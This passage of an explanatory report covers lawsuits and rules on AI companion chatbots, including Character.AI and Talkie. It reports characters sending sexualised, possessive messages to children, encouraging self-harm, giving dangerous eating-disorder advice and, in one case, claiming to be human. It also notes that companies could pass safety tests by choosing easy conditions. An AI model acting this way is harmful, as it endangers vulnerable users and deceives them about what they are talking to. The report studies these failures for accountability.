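Forty attorneys general have asked the court to protect users' chat histories and to require any buyer to add age verification, limits on minors' conversations and crisis safeguards. They also want users to be able to delete their data. Deleting these very private histories would protect users, but it would also remove the best record of how conversations went wrong and make the causes harder to study.

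### Apple removes Talkie

In November 2026, Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store worldwide. Talkie belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax and had about 11 million monthly users. Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had shown Apple evidence that Talkie's characters sent children sexualised, degrading and possessive messages. One mother found such messages in her 12-year-old daughter's chats.

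Mint's *What is Talkie?* reports that Apple said it had removed Talkie because of sexual content but didn't specify whether minors were involved. The removal therefore doesn't confirm the journalists' other allegations. Talkie remained on Google Play, while its website began blocking visitors from Australia and the UK.

The app was rated 18+, but users only had to select an age category to get in. Australian government data suggests that about 50,000 children aged 10 to 17 had used it, according to the Romanian article *Apple a retras o aplicație AI după o investigație despre copii*.

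### What the documents show about causes

The Talkie investigation offers the most direct evidence of a cause. The journalists found that MiniMax had published instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". If the app used those instructions, a jealous message was what the company had asked for, rather than an accident of sampling or a sign that the character had drifted. But nobody has shown that the instructions were part of the input in the 12-year-old's chats. Internal documents also describe engineers noticing that people talked for longer once they formed a stable emotional bond with a character.

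Kentucky also makes claims about causes, including that Character.AI used models trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets", which can lead to harmful output. The claim is plausible but too general to explain why one character encouraged self-harm when another might have offered help.

Kentucky also alleges that the company reused people's data to fine-tune its model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*. The 40 attorneys general make a similar claim in the court notice quoted in The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. If these allegations are true, the Reddit users who thought characters learn from strangers' conversations were partly right, because one person's habits could affect another person's character after the company retrained the model. That still wouldn't prove that those habits caused any particular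 reply.

Kentucky makes more specific claims about filters. It alleges that users could click past warnings about suicide, and that warnings about content promoting anorexia appeared only after the character had given dangerous advice. A filter would produce such late warnings if it ran after the service had shown the reply. An engineer with access to the software could check this fairly easily.

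The evidence above does not establish how often the models fail. Kentucky alleges that the company knew of "widespread" harmful chats, but the Reuters account of the unredacted filing includes only quoted chats and a user's email, not figures from the company's own tests.

IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex* describes internal documents from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general brought against Meta. According to the article, the documents show that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety teams had warned of romantic or sexualised conversations. The documents are evidence about who made the decision and what they had been told, but they don't explain how the model came to write such messages.

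### Who answers for a reply?

A company that argues users steer these conversations and largely get what they ask for has a weak case when the user is a child. Even an adult may not have written every message they send. Talkie suggests replies that steer conversations towards flirtation, according to the Herald Sun's *Inside the 'AI playground'*. If the woman taps a suggestion telling Matthias she can't stop thinking about him, she will appear in the log to have started the romance, although the app wrote the line.

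Character.AI defended itself against Pennsylvania's lawsuit by saying that its characters are user-created fiction and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Creators do influence what their characters say, since a person who writes a violent character has asked for violence, but they don't choose the model or the filter. Garcia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania all sued the company.

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told AI companies that their access to data about conversations made them "the most immediate line of defense", as TechSpot's *44 attorneys general warn AI firms* reports. This is a practical reason for holding the service responsible. A service can also change the system prompt, the filter and the age checks, and see the results. Some operators accept this responsibility. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a small roleplay app in Romania and reads flagged chats with his wife, told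 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that a company interested only in money would "drop all guardrails", which he called irresponsible. He also said stronger age verification would drive users away.

A company can fairly argue that it can't predict every message. This may not help it much in court, because Kentucky's deception claim depends on what the company told the public and what it knew. A judge could decide that claim without determining whether a given reply came from chance, the description or the training data. This is one reason researchers might learn little about causes even if Kentucky wins clearly.

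Responsibility could also extend to the developer of the underlying model. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Chai and Replika. According to the New York Attorney General's release *Attorney General James and Bipartisan Coalition Urge Big Tech Companies*, they argued that companies that produce generative models must mitigate the harm their products cause, and that developers may be liable under state criminal laws. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

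Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it played no role in developing the company's products. But it settled with Garcia, so the court won't rule on that defence in her case. Character.AI used to say it had built and trained its models "from the ground up", which made it both the model developer and the service operator. When a service modifies another company's model, the operator and the developer can blame each other, as Latitude and OpenAI did over AI Dungeon.

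### What the rules require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires services to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have safety protocols meant to reduce the risk of suicide and other mental health harm. For minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours and safeguards against sexually explicit content. Character.AI's active users average two hours a day on the app, so someone with that habit would stop before the first reminder.

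A character can also contradict a notice from the service. In November 2026, Phillips, a law scholar, asked a Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde whether he was human, and the chatbot said yes. The answer fits the role, and some system prompts forbid characters from admitting that they are AI. Kilpatrick advises companies to ensure that their chatbots never claim to be human when users ask.

New York and Utah have also enacted chatbot rules, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. New York's law requires companion services to remind users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children. Such an inquiry can require companies to hand over information, but it doesn't set a safety standard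 for their products.

Neither Kilpatrick nor Bloomberg Government mentions a requirement in California's law to test models over long conversations. The attorneys general asked for testing in their December 2025 letter, which is not legally binding. California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* reports that they want companies to run "reasonable and appropriate" tests for sycophantic and delusional output before releasing a model, and to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue.

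A company could claim to meet that request by asking its model a few hundred separate questions. This would miss most failures of the kind found in *CompanionSafe*, which came after the first reply. A testing rule aimed at escalation would have to specify how long the conversations must be and how the simulated user should behave. Otherwise, companies could choose conditions in which their characters rarely fail.
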